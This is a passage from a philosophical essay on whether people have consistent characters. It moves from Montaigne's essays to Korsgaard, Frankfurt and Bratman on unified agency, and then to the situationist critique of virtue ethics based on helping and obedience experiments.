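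Prat traces Montaigne's doubts about a cure to Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue about knowledge from which Montaigne borrowed some fifty times. In the dialogue Lucullus, the general from the anecdote, takes the Stoic side and objects to scepticism by asking where constancy could come from if people knew nothing for certain. Montaigne accepted that constancy needs certain knowledge, but he didn't think people had any. He described human reason as an instrument of lead and wax, which anyone can bend to fit any conclusion. People who can only go by what seems likely will change course whenever something else seems likelier.

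Prat also argues that, for Montaigne, reflection makes inconstancy worse. In a passage added in 1588, Montaigne finds himself timid and insolent, talkative and taciturn, lying and truthful, depending on which way he turns. If so, Seneca's advice to Lucilius to examine himself would make him less constant. But Montaigne also writes that he speaks of himself in different ways because he looks at himself in different ways, so some of the variety he found may have come from how he was looking rather than from changes in himself.

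### No plan, or too many pieces

Montaigne gives two explanations for why people are inconsistent, without distinguishing between them. The first is that they deliberate about parts of their lives but never about the whole. He compares them to a man who buys paints without knowing what he will paint, and to an archer who adjusts his bow before choosing a target. The second is that people are "all patchwork", made of parts that act independently of one another and from one moment to the next.

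These explanations differ on whether a plan would be enough to make people consistent. If people only lack a plan, they could make one, and Montaigne says that a man who set definite laws in his own head would behave consistently throughout his life. If people consist of pieces that act separately, a plan might come from only one piece, and the others need not follow it. It is easy to believe that people lack a plan, since few have ever deliberately decided what their whole life is for. Montaigne's evidence for separate pieces is mostly anecdotes, along with his observations of himself.

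### How good the examples are

Montaigne chose stories with sharp contrasts. Nero's remark is memorable because it was so unlike him, while the death sentences he signed without comment don't get retold. If he said it as a young emperor and became cruel later, it shows that his character changed over time rather than that it varied across situations. Montaigne says everyone can supply plenty of similar examples from his own life, but people are also more likely to remember their own oddest moments. To find out how often people act out of character, someone would have to record their ordinary days as well.

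Some of the acts may also be consistent once we know the motive. Antigonus's soldier risked his life freely when it was painful and guarded it when it became worth having. Lucullus's soldier fought when he had losses to recover and refused when he had none. Both soldiers gave these reasons themselves. Their stories are good evidence that neither man had the trait of courage, but not that either man's values had changed.

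Montaigne's weakest example is a young woman who lived near him during the French civil wars. She threw herself out of a high window to escape a soldier lodging in her house, and then tried to cut her own throat. The soldier had only pestered her and offered her gifts so far, but she was afraid that he would use force. Montaigne treats her as another case of inconsistency because, he says, she was easier to win over both before and after this. But a woman who accepts some men does not contradict herself if she would rather die than let another force her. Her behaviour looks inconsistent only if both acts are treated as tests of her chastity.

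Montaigne writes that ambition can teach men courage, generosity and even justice, and that greed can send a timid shop-boy across the sea in a small boat. People can therefore mislead an observer by doing admirable things for reasons that aren't admirable. It also follows that a man who is brave in war and generous in peace, both out of ambition, is acting from a single motive. In his last lines Montaigne says that a sound judge must look inside people for what moves them, though he wishes fewer would attempt anything so difficult. This doesn't fit well with his advice to look no further than the immediate circumstances.

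### The ruling pattern

Montaigne begins "Of Repentance", an essay he probably wrote in 1586 and published in his third book of essays in 1588, by saying that everything in the world wavers and that he cannot keep his subject still. A few pages later, in the Early Modern Texts translation, he says that everyone who listens to himself discovers "a pattern all his own, a ruling pattern", which struggles against his education and the emotions that oppose it. Montaigne says that his own judgment has been the same almost since birth. He also recalls that when his father fainted in his arms, the first words that came to Montaigne were in Latin, his first language, which he had not used for forty years.

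Montaigne brings in the ruling pattern to explain why he rarely repents. He accepts that people can disown something they did in a fit of passion, but he doubts the sudden repentance of someone who has committed the same sin for years, because that person's reason and conscience must have consented to it all along. In Charles Cotton's older translation of *On Repentance*, he calls his own fault "an universal tincture" and not a patch. The earlier essay had compared virtue to a dye so strong that it only leaves the soul by taking the fabric with it. If faults can be as permanent as virtue, Seneca was wrong to think that only a just will can last.

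Montaigne also describes a peasant whom everyone called the Thief. Born a beggar, he stole crops throughout his youth, always from distant fields and never too much from one owner. In old age he was well off and spent his days repaying his victims' heirs. He hated theft but hated poverty more, so he repented only in part. By his own account, he had ranked the two evils in the same order all his life, even though his neighbours saw him change from a robber into a benefactor.

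Montaigne added the list of his own contradictions to the essay on inconsistency in 1588, in the same edition where he introduced the ruling pattern. So he probably had not simply changed his mind since 1580, when the essay first appeared.

The two essays are easier to reconcile if they are about different things. The earlier one denies that most people have a plan for their lives, or virtues that hold in every circumstance. The ruling pattern in the later one is a natural bent that a person discovers in himself rather than chooses. It has to struggle against emotion, so it presumably sometimes loses. Montaigne also says that in the same circumstances he would make the same decisions a thousand years from now. The earlier essay's examples don't contradict this claim, because they show people changing when their circumstances change. Hartle (2013), in *Montaigne and the Origins of Modern Philosophy*,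 adds that this "master-form" belongs to the individual, whereas Aristotle thought a whole species shares one form. A person's master-form can therefore make him recognisable without making him good or very similar to other people.

Montaigne's advice on judging people is also mostly consistent across the two essays. Both warn against drawing conclusions from one striking act. "Of Repentance" recommends judging souls by their settled state, when they are at home, because outside pressure sometimes pushes vicious people to do good and virtuous people to do wrong.

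Montaigne's two essays still conflict over judgment. In the passage he added to the earlier essay, he says that anyone who studies himself finds discord even in his judgment. In "Of Repentance" he says that his own judgment has always been one, and that he acts with the consent of almost all his parts. The "almost" softens the conflict a little, but the two statements can't both be right if he means the same thing by judgment in each.

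Montaigne's claim to have a ruling pattern also rests largely on his own word. Near the end of "Of Repentance", in the Early Modern Texts version, he says he wants people to see him as "uniform throughout". He had criticised biographers for giving their subjects that kind of unity, and he may have given it to himself.

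## The case that acting at all requires a unified self

Montaigne described people as patchwork, made of pieces that act separately. The American philosophers Christine Korsgaard, Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman would all say that if only the pieces acted, the person would not be acting. They ask what separates the things a person does from those that merely happen in her, such as blushes and twitches. Each answers that an action is her own only when it comes from something unified in her. For Korsgaard this is a principle, for Frankfurt an undivided will, and for Bratman a connected set of plans.

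These arguments are about what acting is, so examples of inconsistent people do not refute them directly. If the arguments are sound, Antigonus's soldier had some unity both when he charged and when he held back. But the examples limit what the arguments can prove. An accountant who keeps exact books and cheats at cards seems to do both things herself, so acting can't require more unity than she has, unless her cheating is less than a full action, which is close to Korsgaard's view.

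### Plato's city and soul

Korsgaard (2008) begins *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* by rejecting what she calls the Combat Model, in which reason and passion are rival forces and the stronger one moves the person. She objects that this model leaves out the person who acts. If an action is only the outcome of the fight, it is no more the person's own than a blush is. If the person chooses which side wins, it is unclear who that person is or on what basis they choose.

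Korsgaard takes her alternative, the Constitutional Model, from Plato's *Republic*. Early in the dialogue, Thrasymachus argues that the completely unjust man has the best life. Socrates replies that a gang of robbers who cheated one another could not even carry out a robbery, and that injustice has the same effect inside one person. Korsgaard remarks that this seems false, because unjust people get a great deal done, so Plato needs to explain what a person has in common with a group.

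Plato divides his ideal city into rulers, who decide; soldiers, who enforce the decisions; and farmers, craftsmen and merchants, who supply what the city needs. The matching parts of the soul are reason, spirit and appetite. He argues that these parts are separate because they can conflict, as when a thirsty man refuses a drink because he thinks it will harm him. Korsgaard thinks the parts are there even without conflict. If the drink is harmless and the man drinks it, his appetite has still made a request and something else in him has agreed. A deliberate action therefore has three steps: appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to accept it, and spirit carries out the decision.

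A crowd becomes a city that can act when it has a constitution, which sets out who decides and how. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war unless he is a soldier acting on his rulers' orders. Similarly, a movement counts as a person's action if it comes through her own procedure for deciding. Suppose the accountant has a losing hand and feels an urge to look at her neighbour's cards. If her eyes move before she has thought about it, the glance is not her action, just as the lone Spartan's attack is not Sparta's. If she notices the urge, considers it and looks anyway, she has cheated. This is true even if she still feels torn, just as a country can go to war after a close vote.

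In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical review of Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, Garnett (2011) points out that Korsgaard's comparison of a person to a city is only an analogy. Korsgaard argues separately that a person needs something like a constitution.

### Willing for this occasion only

The argument concerns what Korsgaard calls particularistic willing, which means acting on a reason that applies to this occasion and has no bearing on any other, however similar. She argues that nobody can do this:

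1. A person who acts knowingly must regard herself, and not one of her desires, as the cause of what she does.
2. When her desires conflict, she can regard herself as the cause only if she identifies with the principle by which she chooses between them. If the principle were just another force inside her, she would only be watching a fight.
3. Someone who wills for this occasion only has no such principle. She can't even say that she is following her strongest desire because it is the strongest, since that reason would apply on other days too.
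4. She must therefore identify completely with the desire she is acting on now, and with a different one a moment later.
5. Nothing then distinguishes her from the desires that pass through her. She is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses", and there is nobody to do the acting.

If this is right, a person who wills anything must treat her reason as applying to every case of the same kind. Korsgaard identifies this requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles we could will as universal laws.

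Korsgaard's argument for a unified self allows behaviour to vary. People can adopt a new principle for every occasion, provided that the occasions differ in ways that matter to the decision. They can also hold a principle provisionally, much as we expect a struck match to light, other things being equal, and look for a gust of wind or some other cause when it doesn't. For example, someone might decide to become a doctor simply because she wants to, and then realise that the economy would collapse if everyone did the same. She should then revise her reason to include society's need for doctors. If she had treated her principle as a rule of thumb, she would have expected exceptions and not bothered to revise it.

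The accountant can meet this standard. "I will cheat when the stakes are small and the other players are my friends" applies every Thursday, and "I will keep exact books for my clients" applies every working day. Korsgaard's argument rules out cheating tonight for a reason that wouldn't also apply next Thursday, but it doesn't rule out having one principle for work and another for card games. To rule that out, she would have to show that the difference between clients and friends is irrelevant, and the five steps don't show which differences are relevant.

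### Can a person act without a principle?

Garnett first disputes the claim that a person must identify with a principle. He asks why she could not identify with a higher-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires, such as a wish to be moved by pity more often than by anger. Identifying with this wish means experiencing it as an expression of herself rather than as an outside force. Korsgaard could answer that the person might step back from the wish and see it as one more force. But the person can step back from a principle too, and would then need a further principle to judge it by.

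Korsgaard has replied elsewhere that this regress stops at principles that are part of what acting is. Garnett accepts that there may be such principles, but the argument against willing for one occasion was meant to prove that there are, so their existence can't be one of its premises. He adds that most people avoid Hamlet's fate by stopping their reflection when they have to act, and then acting on whatever principle or desire they identify with at that moment.

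Garnett also offers a counterexample from Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that she ought to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she finds she cannot, although she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants her love for this child to move her now. She doesn't have to want other mothers to do the same, or to do the same herself with a later child. Garnett sees no reason to deny that she acts.

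Korsgaard had argued in a footnote that someone like this could only point mentally at her desire and identify herself as whoever is following the desire she happens to be following, and that this thought is empty. Garnett replies that the mother can recognise her desire as an instance of a type, a mother's love, and still want to act only on this instance. Similarly, her child may know that his blanket is a blanket but refuse another exactly like it.

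The mother is a convincing example of a single action without a principle, but much weaker evidence that someone could live a whole life that way. Her refusal to sign seems to be hers partly because she loved the child yesterday and will presumably love him tomorrow. Someone whose choices were all unconnected would be much more like Korsgaard's heap.

Schlosser finds two further gaps in Korsgaard's argument in his *Review of Self-Constitution*. First, even if nobody can will for one occasion only, it does not follow that people must will universally, because they might follow principles that hold only for the most part. He finds no clear argument against this possibility. Second, he thinks Korsgaard begs the question against philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who hold that an action is an event that a person's own beliefs and desires cause in the right way. They would deny that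 this makes her a spectator, since her desires are part of her.

Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, describes the same division between naturalistic and normative conceptions of agency. On the naturalistic conception, someone is an agent when certain of his mental states cause his movements, while on the normative one, a person constitutes his own agency. Her argument will have little force for anyone who starts from the naturalistic conception, though such a philosopher can still believe in unified agents. Schlosser notes that a follower of Hume may well think of the self as an organised system rather than a mere bundle, but won't agree that Kant's imperative has to organise it.

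### Is evil action possible?

Korsgaard herself raises an objection to both Plato and Kant. If acting requires following the principles of reason, and morality is one of them, then a murderer would not be acting at all, and it would be hard to blame him for what happened.

Korsgaard answers it by comparing an action to a house. A house is a shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. Its builder was doing the same thing as a good builder, but doing it badly. In her view, a bad action is likewise a defective attempt at the same activity as a good one. She still held a version of this view in 2024, when *How We Can Be Free* argued that conforming to reason's principles is part of what willing is, but that not every attempt at willing succeeds.

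This answer works only if the unity that makes people agents comes in degrees. Korsgaard finds these degrees in Plato's ranking of souls. The just soul comes first, followed by souls governed by love of honour, by cautious concern for money, by passing desire and by a single obsession. The first three of these inferior souls stay unified only in favourable circumstances. A man who lives for honour may be unable to surrender even when surrender would save his city. A cautious man represses his expensive desires until a strong enough temptation comes along.

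Korsgaard illustrates government by passing desire with a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a shop to look at a book, but before he reaches it he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar for a beer. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having the beer and is in too much pain to study. Each desire has prevented him from satisfying the one before.

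By this standard the accountant is not fully unified either, because her principles for clients and for family would conflict if her brother became a client.

In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett argues that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. Korsgaard's argument against willing for a single occasion is about whether a person has a constitution at all, which doesn't seem to be a matter of degree. Her ranking of souls is about how good a constitution is. To connect the two, she must show that a better constitution gives a person more of the unity that acting requires. But republics deliberately separate the powers of government, and nobody concludes that their constitutions are defective for lack of unity.

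Jeremy is also a poor example of disunity, because he acts on one principle all evening, which is to follow his strongest desire. A just person could have the same evening through bad luck. Garnett imagines that the book is a rare edition Jeremy wants for his father, and that Jeremy hopes to win Neil's love. He could then have had a good reason for every change of plan and still have come home with nothing done. The tyrant lets nothing distract him from his obsession, yet Korsgaard ranks him below Jeremy. She suggests that he resembles a psychotic who organises everything around a delusion and loses his grip on the world, but she admits that this is only a sketch.

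So Atreus is as much a problem for Korsgaard as he was for the Stoics. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, offers her some help by arguing that highly effective villains are common in fiction and rare in life. Hitler, on Chappell's account, got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon. This isn't persuasive, because a man with lazy habits can have fixed aims and get other people to carry them out, and Chappell grants that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. Chappell finds the painter Gauguin a harder case. By leaving his family to paint in Tahiti, Gauguin may have both acted immorally and become more unified.

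Korsgaard says that her argument does not show that we need to act morally, and that deriving moral content from the form of a principle takes further work. This weakens the objection that she makes evil impossible, since her argument so far does not rule out Atreus's principles. It also means that Atreus can have the unity she has argued for up to that point.

### Frankfurt's wholehearted will

Frankfurt thinks a person can be unified without a universal principle. In a 1971 paper he compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Both take the drug, but Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict is helpless against a force that is not his own. The two men differ in their second-order desires, meaning which of their desires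 they want to act on. Someone with no preference of this kind is a "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest.

Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that a person's second-order desires can conflict. She might then need a third-order desire to settle which of them is really hers, then a fourth-order desire, and so on without end. Adding levels may not help anyway. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so something else must explain why it represents the person.

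Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively. He compared her to someone checking a sum, who could keep going but has a good reason to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. But a commitment is one more thing in her mind, and she might have doubts about it too.

In 1992 Frankfurt turned to the idea of satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no active interest in changing her relation to it. Satisfaction is an absence of restlessness or resistance, not another attitude that would itself need endorsing, so the regress ends. A person is wholehearted when she is satisfied with being moved by one desire rather than its rival, even if the rival remains. A recovering alcoholic, for example, can want a drink every evening and still be wholehearted about staying sober.

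Having no interest in changing a desire is a rather weak basis for calling it one's own. A woman might have no interest in changing anything because she is depressed. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that her lack of interest come from her understanding of her own state of mind, but people who are resigned to their lives sometimes understand themselves very well. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* interprets Frankfurt as trying to avoid passivity in how people care about things. If that was his aim, he needed to rule out resignation.

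David Velleman, another American philosopher, made a different objection in his essay "Identification and Identity" (2002). Following Augustine, Frankfurt had described a divided will as a disease. Velleman discussed a patient Freud called the Rat Man, who loved his father and, according to Freud, also unconsciously hated him. The man was tormented by thoughts of rats torturing his father, who was already dead. He also did things and then undid them. He once moved a stone out of the road in case the carriage of the woman he loved hit it, then decided this was absurd and went back to put the stone where it had been.

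Velleman argued that the Rat Man was ill because he had tried to be wholehearted, even though he seems like someone who needed to be more so. Most sons live with mixed feelings about their fathers. The Rat Man refused to accept his hatred as his own, so it came out in symptoms that he could neither understand nor control. Frankfurt had prescribed disowning one side of a conflict, but doing so caused this patient's trouble. Velleman thought he would have done better to admit that he both loved and hated his father.

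A defender of Frankfurt can reply that disowning a desire is different from hiding it from oneself. The recovering alcoholic knows all about the craving he disowns, whereas the Rat Man did not know about his hatred, so any satisfaction he had could hardly have rested on understanding his own mind. This reply seems right, and it means that wholeheartedness need not be repression. But Velleman's objection still has force, because someone who has repressed a feeling will find no resistance when she looks for it and will feel wholehearted, so she cannot tell that she is undivided just from feeling that way.

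One can also accept Frankfurt's definition without his ideal. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* adopts his distinction between ambivalence and wholeheartedness but denies that wholeheartedness is better.

### What plans do for the accountant

Bratman agrees with Frankfurt that a person governs herself when her own standpoint guides what she does. He adds that for creatures like us this standpoint consists largely of plans. People have limited time and attention, so they can't reconsider everything each morning.

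Suppose that in January the accountant decides to finish a client's audit by the end of March. According to Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), such a plan settles whether she will take on the work, so she stops debating it. It also gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get the bank statements and whether to hire an assistant, and it rules out conflicting options, such as a skiing holiday in the last week of March. She can fill in most of the details later. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman holds that planners are subject to norms of consistency, of coherence between means and ends, and of stability over time. The accountant would violate the norm of consistency if she planned to spend 28 March both in the office and skiing.

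A policy does the same for a whole class of cases. Some of the accountant's policies are about what to do, such as never accepting gifts from clients. Others are about how much weight to give a consideration when she deliberates. At work she gives no weight to what a client would pay her for a favourable entry. When she refused the bribe, she may well have wanted the money, but she didn't treat wanting it as a reason to take it. At cards she gives a lot of weight to winning and very little to the rules. When her brother's creditors call, she gives his safety more weight than the truth.

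On Bratman's theory she could be governing herself in all three places, because each time she reasons from a policy of her own, though an observer who saw only her acts might think she had followed her strongest impulse each time. Her policies represent where she stands because they organise her thought and conduct over months and years, so the theory doesn't need a little person inside her head who decides which desires to back.

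An agent might govern herself at every moment and still fail to do so over time. Bratman borrows an example from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. The young man thinks neither value outweighs the other, so either choice would be his own. If he decides to stay and later decides to fight, he acts on a value of his own each time. But his two decisions lack the connections that a plan would have given them, so Bratman concludes that the man governs himself less over the whole period than if he had stuck to his first choice.

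Plans also come in levels. A student who switches from criminal law to tort law changes part of her plan but keeps her larger plan of earning a law degree. If she has learned something that makes tort the better choice, persisting with criminal law would be stubborn. Bratman's theory therefore allows a good deal of change.

Bratman considers one argument for why it matters whether a person's plans are connected over time. Plans are for settling questions, so a person who governs herself by plans will let those questions stay settled. He concedes that this is inconclusive, because someone could reply that a plan settles a question only for as long as the person thinks the case for the plan is strong.

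He then compares one person at different times to several people acting together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends to do it partly through the other's intention, and they fit their smaller plans to each other's. The accountant does something similar with herself. In January she intends her plan to lead her to finish in March, and in March she fills in the rest of the plan to fit what she decided in January. The parallel is only partial, because what she does in March can't affect what she did in January. The builders of a medieval cathedral are a closer match, since each generation continued the work of people who could not respond to them.

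This comparison explains why it can be satisfying to carry on with a plan, but it doesn't show that a person always has a reason to. Groups are sometimes better off breaking up, and a person's earlier plan may have been foolish. Bratman discusses a case of temptation in which someone resolves in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party. At the party she thinks that more would be better, though she would regret it the next day. If she keeps her resolution she acts against her present judgment, and if she drops it she breaks the connection with her plan. Bratman suggests that she may also care about governing her own life over time, and that this concern can lead her to judge that one glass is better after all. His argument depends on her having this concern, and he grants that others can outweigh it. A person who cared very little about governing her life over time would have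 correspondingly little reason to stick to her plans.

### One action, one project or a whole life

Frankfurt's argument, if sound, establishes the least. It requires a person to be wholehearted only about the desire that moves her and any desires that compete with it. The accountant can be wholehearted about honesty on Wednesday and about cheating on Thursday, because the two desires never compete. Frankfurt can account for more consistency by appealing to love, which usually lasts. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) held that reason and love give people decisive motives and strict limits on what they do. Loving her brother could organise much of the accountant's conduct for decades, but it would not determine how she plays cards.

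Korsgaard's argument against willing for one occasion would establish enough unity for one action and for all the cases the agent must count as the same. She wants to establish much more. She accepts that some people may stay unified only in good conditions, but argues that nobody can choose in advance to be like this. The choice would be a conditional commitment to one's own unity, and if the person lost that unity, no one would be left to have kept the commitment. The accountant, however, has left open what she will do if her brother becomes a client, as planners usually do with remote possibilities. She has not decided to give up her unity in that case, and she could still settle the matter if it arose.

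In her book Korsgaard also extends the demand for unity across time, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young socialist Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and wants the peasants to have it. He also expects to become more conservative, so he gives the land away in a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse even if he begs. Korsgaard says that he is "in a condition of war with himself", because he treats his own future reasons as obstacles. Chappell explains Korsgaard's point with her question: if the wife can hold him to his decision, why can't he? The nobleman might answer that he knows himself. Garnett observes that even a thoroughly virtuous person might have good evidence that she would decline morally, and might then have a duty to take similar precautions. If so, a person can act well without being unified with her future self.

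Bratman's theory would establish unity within a project and some coordination among the projects a person has at the same time. The accountant's audit, her card evenings and her visits to her brother all have to fit into one diary and one budget, but they don't need a common purpose, and she can weigh considerations differently in each. If she had to choose between keeping exact books and keeping her brother safe, her policies would conflict and she would have to work out a new one. Bratman's norms would require the new policy to fit with her other plans, but they would not determine whether the books or her brother should come first. Millgram doubts that a person needs even this much unity across the different stretches of her life, and Bratman calls Millgram's *Segmented Agency* a "deep challenge" to his own account of self-governance.

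## The case that character traits are tied to particular situations

Under Bratman's theory, the accountant can have one policy for clients and another for cards, and she could explain the difference. The American philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris suspect that much of the variation in people's conduct has no such explanation. They think whether someone helps a stranger can depend on things she would never offer as a reason, such as whether she has just found a coin. They drew this view from experiments that social psychologists had run decades earlier, and used it to argue against philosophers who follow Aristotle in basing ethics on traits such as courage and honesty.

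### The argument in four steps

The argument that Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, put forward goes roughly like this:

1. If most people had global traits such as compassion, they would usually act compassionately wherever the situation called for it, even if something made that slightly harder.
2. In experiments, small changes with no moral importance greatly alter how many people act compassionately.
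3. Most people therefore lack the global trait of compassion, and probably lack other global traits too.
4. People do behave predictably when the same kind of situation recurs, so they probably have local traits.

The third step goes beyond the evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman and Doris focused on compassion because psychologists had studied helping far more than other moral conduct, and they expected research on other traits to turn out the same way. They also think most people are not cruel or dishonest in the global sense.

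In the abstract of his 1999 paper, reproduced on PhilArchive, Harman argued that ordinary moral thought commits the "fundamental attribution error", explaining what someone did by her character while overlooking her circumstances. He concluded that there was no evidence for character traits of the relevant kind. Ten years later, in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) was more cautious. He denied that social psychology shows there are no such traits, and said only that it should make people less confident that there obviously are. He compared someone who believes in traits from personal experience to a psychotherapist who believes in her own method because she has seen it work.

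If Harman is right, knowing many people who seem honest is weak evidence that they have a global trait of honesty. But it doesn't follow that they lack one. The case that most people lack global traits depends on the experiments.

### What the experimenters did

Doris opens with a 1972 study by the psychologists Isen and Levin. They left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers to find, but not for others. As each caller came out, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in their path. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 (88%) helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not (4%).

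*Virtue, character and situation* (Webber, 2006) describes a 1969 study in which Latané and Rodin asked students to fill in questionnaires for what looked like market research. The woman in charge went into the adjoining office, and the students soon heard a crash, a scream and about a minute of cries that she couldn't get something off her ankle. The sounds were a recording, though only 6% later said they had suspected it. Of the students who were alone, 70% offered help, compared with 7% of those who shared the room with a stranger. The stranger was the experimenters' assistant, who looked up at the scream and then went back to the questionnaire.

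In a 1973 study, Darley and Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student came across someone slumped in a doorway who seemed to need help. Of the students who had been told they were late, 10% stopped to help, compared with 45% of those told they were on time and 63% of those told they were early. Some students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference. The religious and moral views that students had given in a questionnaire made no significant difference either.

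Milgram put people under much more pressure. In his experiment five, each participant asked a man in another room a series of questions and gave him what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The man, an actor, refused to go on at 150 volts, screamed at 270, and was silent for the last eight shocks. Whenever a participant objected, the experimenter politely told him to continue, and gave up only after four such replies. Eighty percent of participants went to at least 270 volts, and 65 percent went to 450. People to whom Milgram described the procedure had predicted that at most 1 or 2 percent would go to the end, and none thought they would go beyond 300 volts themselves.

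Changing who gave the orders had a large effect. When someone who seemed to be another volunteer took over from the experimenter, only 20% went to the end. When two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts about whether to continue, every participant stopped then or one step later. Cruel people would presumably have sided with the experimenter who wanted to go on, so this result is good evidence that most participants were not cruel.

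Doris also cited the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. This is much weaker evidence. Webber points out that the researchers had no control group and that one or two domineering guards may have led the others.

### Are the changes really trivial?

The second step of the argument is that small, morally unimportant changes have large effects. Finding a dime is the best example of such a change, but its effect is the least well established. Webber reports that repetitions of the study gave "wildly differing results". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions replication problems, but adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. For example, people are more willing to answer survey questions when the sun is shining. Webber objects that these studies involve only minor favours, and that nobody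 had shown that such small changes affect whether people help someone in serious distress.

Milgram's result is much better supported. Webber says that researchers repeated the experiment with thousands of people in various countries over three decades, and consistently found that about 65% went to the end. But a scientist who insists that the experiment must continue is not a trivial feature of the situation. The calm stranger and the warning about being late fall between the trivial and the significant. A calm stranger might be a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, and a student who is late has people waiting for him.

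So the evidence is weakest for the claim the argument most needs, that trivial features of a situation strongly affect behaviour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, an entry he co-wrote, Doris answers doubts of this kind by arguing that philosophers should rely on trends across many studies rather than on a few famous ones. The entry adds that most of the scientists involved accept that behaviour is highly sensitive to situations. That is a good reason not to abandon the argument over the dime study alone, but it does not yet show that trivial features have such a strong effect.

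Another doubt is whether people behave the same way outside experiments. Philpot and colleagues (2019), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, analysed 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Unlike in Latané and Rodin's study, nobody had instructed any of the bystanders to do nothing. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, but this is weaker evidence about the character of each bystander. On average there were about 16 bystanders and fewer than four intervened, so roughly three-quarters did not. The recordings are therefore better evidence that crowds often contain someone who will help than that most people would help.

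### Fragmented characters

An accountant's friends and clients may all find her predictable. Doris can explain this without global traits, which would hold across many kinds of situations. Her clients see her at work and her friends see her at the card table, so each group repeatedly sees her in similar situations. Doris attributes stable behaviour like hers partly to local traits, which are tied to particular situations, and partly to the regularity of people's lives.

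Doris thinks local traits can be very narrow. A person might reliably pick up a stranger's papers when she has just found a dime, and reliably walk past when she hasn't. According to Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, Doris would replace physical courage with separate kinds for battlefields, storms, heights and wild animals. He might also distinguish courage under rifle fire from courage under artillery fire.

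Doris calls a personality made up of many such local traits "fragmented", because the same person can have both good and bad ones. His examples include the Nazi doctor Wirths, who secretly treated Jews after it had become illegal and later became a war criminal at Auschwitz. Wirths did these things at different times, so his character may have changed. A review of Doris's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions clearer cases, men who were murderers by day and good fathers at home. The accountant is a much milder case. Doris adds that a fragmented set of traits may serve a person well in the life she has chosen or fallen into.

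According to the same review, Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what a "situation" is. Someone might be honest at work, or honest only about money, or honest only when her own ambitions are not at stake, and we can't tell from his theory which of these to expect. Alfano adds that philosophers usually define a virtue by the reasons it responds to, as generosity responds to other people's needs. But a trait like "generosity while in a good mood" is defined partly by the good mood, which is not a reason to be generous.

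Webber objects that narrow traits are of little use for predicting what people will do. Suppose a man usually stops for people in trouble, except when he is late or when his companion ignores them. We would expect him not to stop if he were late and also had such a companion. But if each combination of circumstances has its own local trait, we have no basis for that prediction, because this combination is new. Doris could avoid this problem by grouping similar situations together, but the wider the groups, the more his local traits will resemble global ones.

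### Compassion may lose to something else

Several critics reject the first step of the argument. A compassionate person has other concerns too, so she won't act compassionately every time she has the chance. Webber treats a trait as a disposition to feel a certain inclination with a certain strength, and behaviour as the result of competing inclinations. Some of Milgram's participants sweated, shook and even cried as they pressed the switches, which suggests they strongly wanted to stop. They may have felt the same compassion in the laboratory as they did at home, but something there outweighed it.

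Some defenders of virtue go further and suggest that the inclination that prevailed was itself a virtue. Milgram's participants may have been obedient, Latané and Rodin's students may have trusted the stranger's judgment, and the seminary students may have wanted to keep a promise to be on time. Swanson similarly argues in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure* that an Aristotelian virtue is a disposition to respond to reasons, so a virtuous person's behaviour need not look uniform to an observer.

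Doris replies that being on time matters very little compared with checking on someone who may be seriously ill. Some of the students in a hurry didn't notice the person in the doorway, so they can't have weighed his needs against their appointment. It is also hard to see obedience as a virtue when it means shocking a man who has stopped responding. These replies work less well against Webber's version because he claims only that the participants had a lasting disposition to feel for others, not that it was strong enough to be a virtue.

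Neither version explains the effect of the dime, since nobody would say that she left a stranger's papers on the ground because she had found no money in a telephone. Alfano points out that a mood or a smell isn't even a temptation, since a temptation gives a person some reason to do what she shouldn't. The reply from competing virtues therefore works best for the experiments with serious pressures. Doris can still rely on the experiments with small favours and trivial influences, but their evidence is less secure.

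### Fear of embarrassment

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver replied in 2005 to the claim that situations, rather than anything in the person, explain what people do in these experiments. They argued that people who hear a scream while a stranger sits calmly by are confused and afraid of making fools of themselves. On this account, the stranger affects them only because they already fear embarrassment, and people don't realise how strong this fear is.

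This explains the bystander study well, and it also allows that someone could be very consistent in a way nobody had thought to measure. For example, a man who always does whatever is least embarrassing would seem erratic to an observer looking for compassion, because he might help at a road accident where everyone is helping, ignore a scream when others ignore it, and give generously when the collection plate comes round.

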